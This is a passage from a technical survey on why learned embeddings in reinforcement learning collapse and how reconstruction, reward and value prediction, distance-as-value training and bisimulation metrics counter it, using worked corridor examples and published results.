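An embedding that only has to support good actions can omit anything the task doesn't need. Adding a decoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the observation from the embedding, penalizes such omissions. Suppose each observation of the corridor is a strip of eleven pixels, with the agent's pixel at 1 and the others at 0. If the embedding is constant, the decoder gets the same input every time, so its best output is the average picture, with 1/11 in every pixel and a squared error of 0.91 per picture. An encoder that keeps the position allows an error of zero. The pixels are fixed, so collapse can't lower this loss the way it lowers a self-prediction loss, whose target shrinks along with the encoder's output.

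Reconstruction alone doesn't fix the scale of the embedding. A decoder can redraw the strip from φ(x) = 0.04x as well as from φ(x) = x, but at the smaller scale all eleven positions pass a success threshold of 0.5. A variational autoencoder (VAE) limits this by adding noise. For each latent coordinate, its encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder has to redraw the image from a random draw z = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Training maximises

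E[log p(s|z)] − β·KL(q(z|s) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second uses the KL divergence to measure how far q(z|s), the encoder's distribution for image s, is from the prior p(z), a standard Gaussian. For one coordinate, the divergence equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of q(z|s). If two embeddings lie 0.04 apart and σ is 1, the noise hides the difference between them. The encoder can reduce σ, but reducing it to 0.01 adds 4.1 per coordinate to the divergence. Spreading the means apart usually adds less.

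### Practising on imagined goals

*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* used a VAE to build RIG, an agent that sets its own goals. RIG takes the mean μ as the embedding φ(s) and works as follows:

1. A random policy collects images, and the VAE trains on them.
2. RIG fits a Gaussian to the embeddings and draws a goal embedding from it, so practice requires no goal images.
3. The policy pursues this goal with the reward −‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖.
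4. RIG also relabels the goals of stored steps. Half of the goals come from the Gaussian and half from states that the agent reached later in the same episode.
5. The VAE continues to train on the images that the improving policy collects.

The researchers varied these choices in simulated tasks with a robot arm. Mixing the two sources of replacement goals worked best, by a large margin on the puck-pushing task. Latent distance led to faster learning than pixel distance. The Mahalanobis distance did worse than the Euclidean one, probably because it divided each coordinate's error by σ, so a small σ produced very large rewards. With σ = 0.01, an error of 0.1 counts as 10. A VAE that started untrained and learned only from the agent's own images was also good enough to train a good policy. The main experiments used β = 5, and values from about 1 to 10 were effective.

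On a real robot, RIG left the puck 4.5 cm from its target on average, compared with 14.9 cm for an agent rewarded by pixel distance. The researchers measured these distances by hand over 15 attempts. During training they had no access to the puck's position, so their learning curve showed only the latent-distance reward. Such a curve could also rise if the embeddings shrank, so the hand measurements are better evidence.

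### Posterior collapse

The KL term can cause collapse despite the reconstruction loss. It is zero when the encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, and z then contains no information about the image. This is called posterior collapse because q(z|s) is the approximate posterior. In RIG, every embedding would lie at the origin and the reward would be 0, its maximum, in every state. The Gaussian fitted to the embeddings would have no spread, so every practice goal would be the same point.

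A linear encoder and decoder show when this happens. Let the loss be half the squared pixel error plus β times the KL divergence. Suppose one feature of the scene changes the image along a single direction, with variance v summed over all pixels. Setting the derivatives of the loss to zero shows that the best embedding of this feature has variance

1 − β/v if v > β, and 0 otherwise.

With β = 5, a feature with v = 100 has an embedding variance of 0.95. At v = 6 the variance is 0.17, and at v = 4 the encoder drops the feature. If v is below β for every feature, the embedding collapses completely.

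*Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) proves that a linear VAE may avoid posterior collapse if σ is fixed rather than set by the encoder. In the example, fixing σ² at 0.1 lowers the threshold for v from 5 to 0.5.

Values of β from different projects are hard to compare because the threshold depends on how the code computes pixel error. For an 84 × 84 colour image, which contains 21,168 numbers, averaging the error instead of summing it has the same effect as multiplying β by 21,168.

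Researchers have observed posterior collapse in several agents. In *Variational Autoencoders for exteroceptive perception in reinforcement learning-based collision avoidance* (2024), some early models nearly collapsed, and choosing a suitable β fixed this. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees* (2021) trained a VAE with discrete latent states on CartPole, the pole-balancing task. When training sampled uniformly from stored experience, the model ended up using only two latent states. Changing the loss weights gradually and replaying poorly modelled steps more often kept more states in use. However, *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) warns that these changes make training focus on spreading out the latent states, so the model learns less about how the environment behaves.

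### When the model can't predict the observation

In world models of the Dreamer family, which train a policy on imagined rollouts, the prior is the distribution over the next latent state that the model predicts before each observation arrives. The KL term compares this prediction with the encoder's output, so information that the model couldn't predict adds to the loss, even when the decoder needs it.

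Holeček and Lisý (2026) prove in *NashDreamer* that a collapsed model can have a lower loss than a correct one under these conditions. They demonstrate the problem in Leduc poker, a small card game with 30 equally likely opening deals. A model that encodes the deal exactly has a KL divergence of log 30, or 3.40. The loss counts this twice, with weights of 1 and 0.1, for a total of 3.74. A model that ignores the cards avoids this penalty but reconstructs them wrongly, which may add less to the loss.

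With the default weights, the model failed to tell the deals apart, and the agent did worse than the same learning algorithm without a world model. Cutting both weights to a tenth, which reduces the penalty for encoding the deal to 0.37, restored most of the performance, although the model still sometimes dealt both players the same card. Removing the KL term's effect on the encoder gave the worst results of the four versions in later training, because the embeddings drifted. Holeček and Lisý argue that the problem is less severe in Atari and Minecraft because chance events there have few outcomes, are mostly predictable from earlier frames, or matter little for strategy.

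A decoder can also ignore the latent vector if another input lets it predict the image. *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (2026) describes a robot video model whose decoder receives the first frame and a latent vector that should describe the motion. In one test, the decoder drew the arm reaching for a cup, whether the vector came from a clip of the arm grasping a tissue or from a clip with no motion. The remedy was to train on pairs of clips with the same first frame but different motion, so that only the latent vector distinguished them. After 13,000 training steps, the decoder reproduced both the moving and the still clip. These vectors represent actions, but a decoder could ignore a goal embedding in the same way if it also received an earlier frame.

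### Small objects

Even without posterior collapse, a model trained on reconstruction can miss details that matter for the task, because the loss sums errors over the whole image. Suppose a cube covers 4 × 4 pixels of an 84 × 84 colour image and differs from the table by 0.5 in each colour channel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving it out adds 12 to the squared error. An error of 0.03 in the brightness of the whole image, which a person would hardly notice, adds 19. Correcting the brightness therefore reduces the loss more than drawing the cube does.

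In *Dreaming*, Okada and Taniguchi (2020) call this problem object vanishing. They show that Dreamer's decoder fails to draw small or thin objects in the right place in five simulated control tasks, which suggests that the embedding doesn't contain the objects' positions. Their agent replaces the decoder with a contrastive loss and scores best on all five tasks. The agent also uses random crops and a separate linear model of the dynamics, so removing the decoder doesn't explain the whole gain. In the original Dreamer experiments, replacing reconstruction with a simpler contrastive loss made performance much worse.

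Moving backgrounds add to the problem because they give the decoder more to reconstruct. Burchi and Timofte (2024) report in *MuDreamer* that DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, sometimes misses objects it needs for the task when the scene contains visual distractions. According to *DreamingV2* (2022), shadows and unfamiliar objects also disturb such models.

In a VAE, the KL term can completely remove a small object from the embedding. In the linear example with β = 5, suppose the arm's movements have a pixel variance of 20 and the cube's have 4. The arm's position then gets an embedding variance of 0.75 and the cube's gets none, so moving the cube would not change the latent distance. With β = 1, the variances would be 0.95 and 0.75, and the cube would contribute almost as much to the distance as the arm.

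RIG's success at pushing a puck shows that a representation trained with a pixel loss can still capture small objects. Little besides the arm and the puck moved in the images, so these two probably accounted for most of the remaining error once the decoder had learned the fixed background.

### Places the agent rarely visits

An autoencoder can also neglect whole regions of the environment. RIG trains its VAE on images the agent has collected and draws practice goals from the VAE's latent space. If the agent rarely enters a region, the VAE represents it poorly and seldom proposes goals there, so the agent still rarely goes there. In a maze experiment in *Imagine Beyond!*, RIG got stuck at the first U-turn, and its prior covered only a small part of the maze. If images from beyond the turn have similar embeddings, the threshold reward may also treat different places there as the same goal.

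The remedy, DRAG (Distributionally Robust Auto-Encoding for goal-conditioned reinforcement learning), gives more weight to images that the VAE models poorly. The weights rᵢ average 1 and maximise

(1/N) Σᵢ (rᵢℓᵢ − λ·rᵢ·log rᵢ),

where ℓᵢ is the VAE's estimated loss on image i, N is the number of images and λ limits how uneven the weights can become. The VAE then trains to reduce the weighted loss. The exact solution makes rᵢ proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/λ). Suppose λ = 1, nine familiar images each have a loss of 1, and one image from beyond the turn has a loss of 3. The unfamiliar image then gets a weight of 4.5 and the others 0.61 each. If its loss rises to 5, its weight jumps to 8.6 and the others fall to 0.16.

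An earlier method, Skew-Fit, is equivalent to using these exact weights, and *Imagine Beyond!* attributes Skew-Fit's instability to such jumps. DRAG instead trains a network to output the weights, with a learning rate 500 times lower than the VAE's. The weights therefore change slowly, and similar images tend to get similar weights.

The experiments covered four mazes and a robot arm enclosed by walls, with six training runs per environment. After four million steps, DRAG reached clearly more of the test goals than RIG or Skew-Fit. RIG stopped improving early, while Skew-Fit often got past the bottleneck but was unstable. These tests measured success by true position.

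Adding methods that favour rarely visited goals didn't improve DRAG further, which suggests that the reweighted VAE already encouraged enough exploration. Choosing goals of intermediate difficulty did help when hard goals could still be selected. But DRAG reweights whole images, not the pixels within them, so a cube that covers 0.2% of every image contributes little to the loss.

### Reconstructing the effect of an action

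A decoder doesn't have to redraw the whole scene. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, trained a robot to adapt to hidden properties of objects, such as whether a door opens by pushing or pulling. Their method, SCOUT, stores its current estimate of these properties in a vector q. After each attempt, it adjusts q by gradient descent to reduce

‖f(q, a, o) − E(o′)‖²,

where o is the observation before action a, o′ is the outcome, E is the outcome encoder and f predicts the outcome's embedding. The policy then uses the new q to choose the next action. If E and f both output the same constant, this error is zero and its gradient is too, so q never changes and the robot can't learn from its mistakes.

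During training, an outer loss trains the policy to imitate correct actions after q has adapted. This can prevent collapse only if the policy needs q to predict those actions. When a door is already partly open, the policy can predict the correct action from its observations without q, so the outer loss no longer trains the encoder to distinguish outcomes. For the door task, Li and colleagues therefore added a decoder that reconstructs how far each point on the door moved, using the outcome's embedding and the positions of the points after the action.

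Removing this reconstruction loss reduced the mean pairwise distance between the embeddings of 120 outcomes by a factor of 644. The encoder's last layer kept the length of each embedding almost constant, so the embeddings collapsed toward the same direction, which a check of their lengths alone would have missed.

| Door success rate | One update of q | Five updates of q |
|---|---|---|
| With reconstruction | 0.83 | 0.97 |
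| Without reconstruction | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Without reconstruction, extra updates hardly helped, as expected when the error provides almost no gradient. On five other tasks, where the robot always had to discover the hidden property by trial and error, the outer loss alone prevented collapse. The adaptation signal collapsed on the door task, and SCOUT has no latent-distance reward. The result is still relevant to latent goals because it shows that a task loss may protect an embedding only when the policy depends on it.

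### Reconstructing embeddings instead of pixels

Liu, Zang and colleagues (2023) introduce ReBis in *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images*. ReBis hides parts of a sequence of images, and a transformer predicts the embeddings of the complete images from what remains and from the actions. An EMA encoder supplies the targets, so this reconstruction loss is a form of self-prediction and can also be minimized by giving every image the same embedding. Liu, Zang and colleagues prove that each gradient update of the loss raises the effective dimensionality of the features, a measure of how many directions they use.

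The theorem relies on assumptions about the data from earlier work by Zhuo and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues describe as mild. It concerns the transformer's output, whereas a latent-distance reward would normally use the encoder's. It also covers only updates that minimize the reconstruction loss, while ReBis minimizes the sum of that loss and another that can lead to collapse when rewards are constant. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the full method's embeddings gain directions at every step. It also doesn't apply to decoders that reconstruct pixels.

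## Reward and value prediction

Reconstruction ties an embedding to pixels, most of which are irrelevant to the task. A decoder-free world model ties it to rewards instead, by predicting the reward and often the value along with the next embedding. Rewards, like pixel values, stay the same when the encoder's output shrinks.

Suppose the corridor pays a reward of 1 at position 10 and 0 elsewhere, and every step succeeds. With a constant encoder, the best prediction is the average reward, 1/11, which has an average squared error of 0.083. An encoder that separates position 10 from the rest allows perfect reward prediction, even if it merges positions 0 to 9. But the next embedding is then unpredictable, because a step right reaches the goal from position 9 and not from position 8. Position 9 therefore needs its own embedding, and so does position 8, because a step right from there leads to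 9. The same reasoning applies down to position 0, so a single reward is enough to separate all eleven positions.

### The auxiliary-task theorem

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, prove a general version of this argument. Their model has an encoder φ, a predictor T and an extra network P that learns to output some function p of the observation, such as the reward. All three train together, without a stop-gradient. The theorem assumes a deterministic environment and zero loss on both tasks, so that for every observation o and action a,

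T(φ(o), a) = φ(o′) and P(φ(o)) = p(o),

where o′ is the observation that follows. Two observations then have different embeddings if they differ in p, or if the same sequence of actions leads from them to observations that differ in p.

To see why, suppose two observations have the same embedding. P receives the same input for both, so they have the same p. T does too, so any given action leads to the same next embedding for both, and therefore to the same p again. This repeats at every step, so no sequence of actions can reveal a difference between them.

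Yu and colleagues tested the theorem on images of zero to eight objects. Each action adds or removes one object, and the reward is 1 when there are exactly four. The objects' shape and colour stay fixed during an episode, while their positions change at random after every action. Training on prediction alone collapsed the embeddings into one cluster, and training on reward alone separated the counts only roughly, into three groups. Training on both produced nine clusters, one for each count, although the reward has only two values. A decoder could not recover the objects' shape, colour or positions from these embeddings.

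The theorem doesn't require an encoder to merge equivalent observations. The clusters sometimes spread into large blobs during training, and the published plots show them at their most compact.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between embeddings. In the corridor without slips, φ(x) = 0.04x can have zero loss on both tasks. The predictor adds 0.04 for each step right, and the reward network outputs 1 only at 0.4. All eleven positions have different embeddings, but all of them pass a success threshold of 0.5.

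### What remains when the losses are not zero

Real training leaves some error. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, analyse this case for a model that predicts the reward and the next embedding. They prove that the true values of two states under a policy satisfy

|Q(s₁, a) − Q(s₂, a)| ≤ K·‖φ(s₁) − φ(s₂)‖ + 2(L_R + γ·K·L_P)/(1 − γ).

L_R and L_P are the largest errors in predicting the reward and the next embedding, γ is the discount factor, and K limits how fast the model's value estimate can change as the embedding moves. If both errors are zero, states with different values can't share an embedding. Small errors weaken this guarantee considerably. With γ = 0.99, a perfect transition model and a reward error of 0.005, two states whose values differ by 1, the whole reward at the end of the corridor, can still have the same embedding.

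Training reduces average errors rather than the largest ones. Gelada and colleagues prove a similar bound for average errors, but it divides the error by how often the policy visits each state. If the policy visits a state once in 1,000 steps, the error is multiplied by 1,000, so the bound guarantees little for rarely visited states.

DeepMDP also penalises networks whose output changes steeply with their input, which can keep the embedding from shrinking too far. If the predicted reward can change by at most 2 per unit of latent distance, two states with correctly predicted rewards of 0 and 1 must lie at least 0.5 apart. With the encoder φ(x) = 0.04x, the reward network would exceed this limit, because its output has to rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.04.

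In practice, the two losses compete. Gelada and colleagues trained DeepMDP on a simple game in which an agent earns reward for running clockwise around a ring-shaped track. Early in training, the transition loss pushed all embeddings close to zero, where the next embedding is easy to predict but the reward isn't. After a few thousand steps, the model learned an embedding that matched the agent's position.

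Gelada and colleagues trained an encoder on Atari using only the two DeepMDP losses, while a Q-learning agent used its embeddings without passing gradients back to the encoder. The embeddings collapsed to zero for every state. Larger batches, meant to include a greater variety of rewards, did not fix this. The agent matched a baseline with a random, untrained encoder only after they added a loss for reconstructing the image.

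When the Q-learning loss also trained the encoder, adding the same two losses improved performance on most of 60 Atari games. In a smaller comparison, adding the transition loss alone worked as well as adding both, while adding the reward loss alone sharply reduced performance on Seaquest. The Q-learning loss was probably a more important anchor than the reward loss in these agents.

### MuZero, EfficientZero and TD-MPC2

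MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2020), avoids the competition by leaving out the transition loss. Its model runs several steps ahead in latent space and learns to predict rewards, values and the policy its search produces. No loss pulls the embeddings together, but predicted embeddings also aren't trained to match the encoder's embeddings of the states they represent, so the distance from a predicted embedding to φ(g) may be meaningless.

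EfficientZero (Ye and colleagues, 2021, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*) adds that missing loss to help the agent learn from about two hours of play. It follows SimSiam in using a stop-gradient and an extra predictor, and it keeps MuZero's other predictions.

TD-MPC2, by Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, uses a similar combination for continuous control. An encoder h turns the state into an embedding, and a dynamics network predicts the embeddings that follow. Other networks predict the reward and the value, and the joint loss is

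L = E Σ_t λᵗ [ ‖z′_t − sg(h(s′_t))‖² + CE(r̂_t, r_t) + CE(q̂_t, q_t) ].

Here z′_t is the predicted next embedding, s′_t is the actual next state, and sg is the stop-gradient. The constant λ ≤ 1 gives later steps less weight. CE is the cross-entropy, a classification loss used because the model sorts rewards and values into bins instead of predicting one number. The value target q_t is the observed reward plus the discounted value that an EMA copy of the value network estimates at z′_t. The policy trains separately, and its gradient never reaches the encoder.

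The stop-gradient removes the target's pull towards collapse, while the reward and value terms penalise an encoder that merges states with different outcomes. TD-MPC2 also normalises the embedding with SimNorm, which splits it into groups of V numbers and applies a softmax to each group:

gᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

The numbers in each group are then positive and sum to 1. The temperature τ controls how strongly the largest number dominates. Hansen and colleagues introduced SimNorm to prevent exploding gradients, and found it essential for stable training. It keeps the length of each group between 1/√V and 1, so embeddings cannot shrink to the origin. An encoder can still give every state the same embedding by outputting the same positive numbers each time.

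TD-MPC2 outperformed earlier methods on 104 control tasks with one set of hyperparameters. Its planner chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward over the next few steps plus the predicted value at the end, so these results show that the embedding supports reward and value predictions, but they don't test distances in the embedding. Maes and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 only on recorded data and found success rates of 12% on Push-T and 4% on the cube task, compared with 94% and 72% for LeWorldModel. They suspect that TD-MPC2 chose actions unlike those in the data, for which its predictions were unreliable, so the low scores aren't evidence of collapse.

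Lim, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *JEDI*, use the same anchors with a diffusion model, which predicts the next embedding by gradually removing noise from a random vector. Their encoder also learns to predict rewards and the ends of episodes. To reduce the risk of collapse, they put a stop-gradient on the target and train the encoder at 0.3 times the denoising network's learning rate. A slower encoder should help the predictor stay close to its optimum, as the theory of the stop-gradient requires. In ablations on five Atari games, performance fell when the encoder learned only from the reward and termination losses, without the denoising loss.

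### Training the encoder through the actor and critic

An agent without a reward predictor can use its actor and critic losses as anchors. *JEPA for RL* (Kenneweg, Kenneweg and Hammer, 2025) tests this on Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task. A transformer embeds the last three frames as 64 numbers, and a small network predicts the next embedding. An EMA encoder supplies the target for this prediction. An actor and a critic learn the task from the embedding.

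They compared four versions over 100,000 steps, with five runs each:

| Losses that trained the encoder | Embeddings | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and critic | no collapse | limited |
| Prediction, actor and critic | no collapse | fastest |
| Prediction only | collapsed | none |
| Prediction and a variance penalty | no collapse | slower than with actor and critic gradients |

When a run collapsed, the average variance of its embeddings across a batch fell below 10⁻⁷, while the prediction loss stayed low. An EMA target was not enough to prevent this, although some runs recovered with longer training.

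Cart Pole gives a reward of 1 for every frame in which the pole is upright, so predicting the immediate reward would hardly help the encoder tell those frames apart. But their values differ, because the agent will collect less future reward if the pole is about to fall than if it stands straight. The critic's loss can train the encoder to represent this difference, and the actor's loss also trains it to represent which way the pole leans. Kenneweg and colleagues always passed both gradients to the encoder together, so their experiment doesn't show which one prevented collapse. Yarats, Zhang and colleagues found that other agents learn better when the actor's gradient is blocked.

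### Goals that no training reward depends on

Reward and value prediction protect only the distinctions that affect the training rewards, now or later. This is useful for an agent that will always pursue those rewards, but a latent goal can depend on anything in the image.

In the counting experiment, suppose the goal image shows four red triangles and the current image shows four blue squares. Both have four objects, so their embeddings fall in the same cluster and the latent distance between them is small. The agent therefore appears to have reached its goal already. Similarly, if a robot's training rewards depended only on a drawer, its encoder could merge all positions of a cube on the table. Any goal for the cube would then seem complete as soon as the drawer matched its goal state.

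Gelada and colleagues found such merging in a version of their game with four identical tracks. The agent starts on a random track and can't leave it. Because the track makes no difference to the reward, DeepMDP gave matching points on different tracks almost the same embedding. This is correct for reward prediction, but with a latent goal, an agent on one track would seem to have reached a goal on another track, which it can never visit.

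Training on more tasks forces the encoder to preserve more distinctions between states. Hansen and colleagues trained one TD-MPC2 agent on 80 tasks, but its encoder also receives a vector that identifies the task, so it can still discard information the current task doesn't need.

Another option is an auxiliary target that depends on the whole image. Yu and colleagues replaced the reward with a fixed random linear function that outputs 256 numbers. This kept the embeddings from collapsing, and a decoder could recover the objects' positions and some of their shape and colour from them. However, the embeddings of two images with the same count were about as far apart as those of two images with different counts, so distance was not a useful measure of progress towards a given count.

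Sparse rewards provide even less protection against collapse. If the recorded data contain no reward, as when an agent has never found it, the reward function is constant, all observations are equivalent, and a constant encoder has zero loss on both tasks.

Sparse rewards do little to prevent collapse. Suppose one recorded state in 1,000 has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. Ignoring the difference gives an average squared error of only 0.001. In the corridor with slips, an encoder with c = 1 has an unavoidable prediction error of 0.09. If both losses have equal weight, a constant encoder has a lower total loss than any encoder with c above about 0.1, even one that predicts every reward perfectly. A much smaller, nonzero c would lower the total loss further, but all positions would pass the success threshold.

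Value prediction spreads the information from a rare reward to earlier states, but the differences between their values can be small. With a discount of 0.99 and an episode that ends at the reward, the values in the corridor rise from 0.90 at position 0 to 1 at position 10. Predicting the average value at every position gives a squared error of only 0.0009. Metrics built from reward differences have the same problem.

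### Distances trained as values

The agent can avoid depending on a few task rewards by treating every recorded state as a possible goal. For each goal g, it pays a cost of 1 for every step until it arrives. The best possible value is then minus the number of steps from s to g, if later costs count as much as earlier ones. Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024), in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, build this value directly from a latent distance:

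V(s, g) = −‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖.

Their method, HILP, trains the encoder with temporal-difference learning. For a recorded step from s to s′, it computes the error

δ = −1 − γ‖φ̄(s′) − φ̄(g)‖ + ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖,

where φ̄ is a target copy of the encoder. The −1 becomes 0 when s is the goal. The loss is τδ² if δ is positive and (1 − τ)δ² if it is negative, with τ between 0.5 and 1 (this τ is unrelated to SimNorm's temperature).

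A constant encoder makes both distances 0, so δ = −1 at every step before the goal. Changing the constant doesn't remove this error, because the reward of −1 per step doesn't depend on the encoder. The reward also sets the scale of the distances. With γ = 0.99, a state one step from the goal should be at distance 1 and a state ten steps away at distance 9.6, so a success threshold of 0.5 would accept only the goal.

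HILP penalises collapse only lightly. It learns from imperfect recordings, in which a detour can make a goal look farther away than it is, so it uses a large τ to penalise distances that are too long more than those that are too short. At τ = 0.95, a constant encoder has a loss of only 0.05 per step, while overestimating the distance by the same amount gives a loss of 0.95. But unlike SIGReg's, HILP's push away from collapse doesn't fade as distances approach zero.

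The choice of goals matters when backgrounds vary. Suppose the encoder represents only the wall's colour and places red and blue episodes 100 apart. If the goal has the other colour, δ = −1 − 99 + 100 = 0 and the loss is zero. If the goal comes later in the same episode, the distance is 0 and the penalty applies at every step. Goals from the same episode therefore discourage slow-feature collapse, but goals from other episodes may not. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) trained HILP with 62.5% of goals drawn from later in the same trajectory and the rest from the whole dataset.

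Park and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Latent distance is the same in both directions, although travel times may not be. Even when travel times are symmetric, it may be impossible to arrange points in a Euclidean space so that their distances match them all. Discounting also compresses long distances. With γ = 0.99, the latent distances to goals 500 and 501 steps away should differ by less than 0.01, a difference that prediction errors can easily hide.

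Quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), which Wang, Torralba and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a directed distance, as Sense does. It pushes the state and goal in each random pair as far apart as possible, while limiting the distance across each recorded step to the cost of that step. In the corridor, each step has a length of at most 1, so the largest possible distance from position 0 to position 10 is 10, the true number of steps. Complete collapse is the worst solution under this objective because it makes every distance 0.

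Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to planning in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*. They trained encoders on random movements with HILP's loss, using either a Euclidean distance or a directed one like QRL's. They then trained the predictor on the finished embeddings, except where noted in the table. The agent had to pass through a door in a wall or cross a maze with a new layout.

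| Planning success (%) | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with EMA target | 46 | 43 | 4 |
| Prediction with variance and covariance penalties | 55 | 89 | 54 |
| Value distance | 63 | 94 | 49 |
| Value distance, trained jointly with prediction | 55 | 75 | 49 |
| Value distance with variance and covariance penalties | 49 | 75 | 39 |
| Directed value distance | 71 | 96 | 63 |

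The value distance worked without any other safeguard, and adding the variance and covariance penalties made planning worse, perhaps because they don't tie distance to travel time. The Euclidean version did worse than penalised prediction in the maze, but by only four of 80 trials. The directed distance did best throughout, even in the wall task, where travel times are the same in both directions. Destrade and colleagues suggest that the directed distance makes the network more flexible.

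They expect the learned distances to be accurate for nearby states and less accurate for distant ones, which the training data cover more thinly. Chance also biases this loss, because a large τ gives most weight to the best recorded outcomes, whether they came from a good action or from luck. If a step to the right in the corridor succeeded only one time in ten, the learned distances could still be close to those for an agent whose steps always succeed.

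## Bisimulation metrics under sparse or constant rewards

HILP charges a fixed cost for every step, which rules out a constant encoder. Bisimulation metrics also build the latent distance from rewards, but they use the difference in reward between two states, and this can be zero everywhere. The on-policy bisimulation distance is

d(s_i, s_j) = |r_i − r_j| + γ·W(P_i, P_j),

where r_i is the average immediate reward that the current policy earns in state s_i, P_i is the distribution over the states that follow, and γ is the discount factor. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Each move is measured with d itself, so the definition is recursive. If every state has only one possible successor, W is simply the distance between the two successors.

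Suppose position 10 of the corridor gives a reward of 1 per step and the other positions give none. If the policy always steps right and then stays at 10, the distance between positions 9 and 10 is 1, because their rewards differ only on the first step. With γ = 0.99, the distance between positions 0 and 10 is 9.6. HILP gives the same two distances. But if the policy always steps left, an agent starting anywhere from 0 to 9 never receives a reward, so the distance between any two of those positions is 0.

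Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) introduced, trains an encoder to match this metric:

1. Draw random pairs of stored states with their rewards.
2. For each state, use a learned dynamics model to predict a Gaussian distribution over the next embedding.
3. Add the difference in reward to γ times the Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians, which has a simple formula.
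4. Adjust the encoder to bring the latent distance between the two states closer to this sum, with a stop-gradient on the Wasserstein term.

The aim is an embedding that ignores whatever doesn't affect reward, such as a video playing behind a robot. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then learns the policy from the embeddings.

### How rewards limit the distances

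Let D be the largest distance between any two states and Δ the largest difference in immediate reward. Moving probability from one distribution to another can't cost more than D, so

D ≤ Δ + γD, and therefore D ≤ Δ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, a reward spread of 1 allows a diameter of up to 100, and a spread of 0.01 allows a diameter of up to 1. If the reward is constant, Δ is 0 and so is the distance between any two states.

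*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) proves this bound and a related equality. If transitions are deterministic and the policy visits states with stable frequencies, the average distance equals the average reward difference divided by 1 − γ. Suppose a policy travels round a loop of 1,000 states, where one state gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. Two random states differ in reward about 0.2% of the time, so with γ = 0.99 the average distance is about 0.2. At least 60% of pairs would then pass a success threshold of 0.5, even though the agent finds the reward on every lap.

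### A reward that the agent has not found

If an agent has never found a sparse reward, every stored state has a reward of 0, so Δ is 0 in its data. In the corridor embedding φ(x) = c·x, two positions from which the agent moves in the same direction keep the same latent distance after the step, so DBC's target is 0.99 times their current distance. Each time the encoder is fitted to its targets, the distances shrink by 1%. Starting from c = 1, all eleven positions pass a threshold of 0.5 after about 300 such rounds. The stop-gradient doesn't prevent this, because the target is already smaller than the current distance.

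The collapsed embedding is accurate for the current policy, which earns nothing from any state. But the policy also takes the embedding as its input. In mountain car, the car has to build up speed by driving back and forth, so the right action depends on its position and velocity. If all states have the same embedding, the policy chooses its actions with the same probabilities everywhere, and the car can reach the top only by luck. Until it does, the agent receives no reward and the targets stay at zero. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong point out that this undermines DBC's convergence proof, which assumes the policy keeps improving.

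An older version of the metric takes the largest difference over all actions instead of following the policy. It would distinguish the corridor's positions even for an agent that always steps left. However, finding this maximum is intractable when actions are continuous, and the agent would still need data that include the reward.

### Correct and premature merging

Bisimulation methods merge some states on purpose. A bisimulation relation groups states that earn the same rewards under every action and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. Two states that differ only in wall colour are grouped together if the colour never affects the reward. Merging positions 3 and 7 of the corridor is premature, because taking three steps to the right reaches the reward from 7 but not from 3. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of such merging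 early in training when rewards are sparse.

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) give examples of correct merging in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*. Their method, VIBES, trains a latent state to predict the reward, and to predict the next latent state as accurately as a second network given the whole history. They tested it on a cube-lifting task with 88 different indoor scenes behind the robot. Only 8.0% of an embedding's nearest neighbours came from the same scene, compared with 40.9% for DreamerV3.

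VIBES also had the highest average score, 701, on six control tasks with changing backgrounds, colours and camera angles. DBC scored 68, the lowest of eleven methods. It did badly even on running and walking, where the reward varies with speed, so sparse rewards can't explain the whole gap.

As with reward prediction, merging states can be correct for the reward but wrong for a latent goal. In a task where an arm has to reach a target, VIBES gave similar embeddings to scenes in which the arm and the target had rotated together. The same joint movements solve these scenes, so the scenes are equivalent for earning the reward. But if the goal image shows the arm pointing up, an arm pointing to the right, toward a target on that side, could appear to have reached the goal.

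*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) reports a similar effect with a reward for reaching a point. When the reward depended on only one of the two, the bisimulation embedding became much less sensitive to the other coordinate. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has to relearn the representation when the reward changes.

### Exploding embeddings and the 2021 remedies

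DBC's embeddings can also spread apart instead of collapsing. The diameter bound assumes real next states, but DBC uses predicted embeddings, which can lie farther apart than any the encoder produces. Suppose the dynamics model always overestimates distances by 5%. Even without reward, the target distance is 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, times the current distance. After 100 rounds of fitting the embeddings to updated targets, they are about 48 times as far apart.

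Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prevent this by limiting the length of the encoder's embeddings and the predicted ones. The limit is half the largest diameter that the bound allows, so it is 50 for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. They prove that a unique metric then exists and satisfies the bound. The limit doesn't prevent collapse, because a constant encoder can satisfy it.

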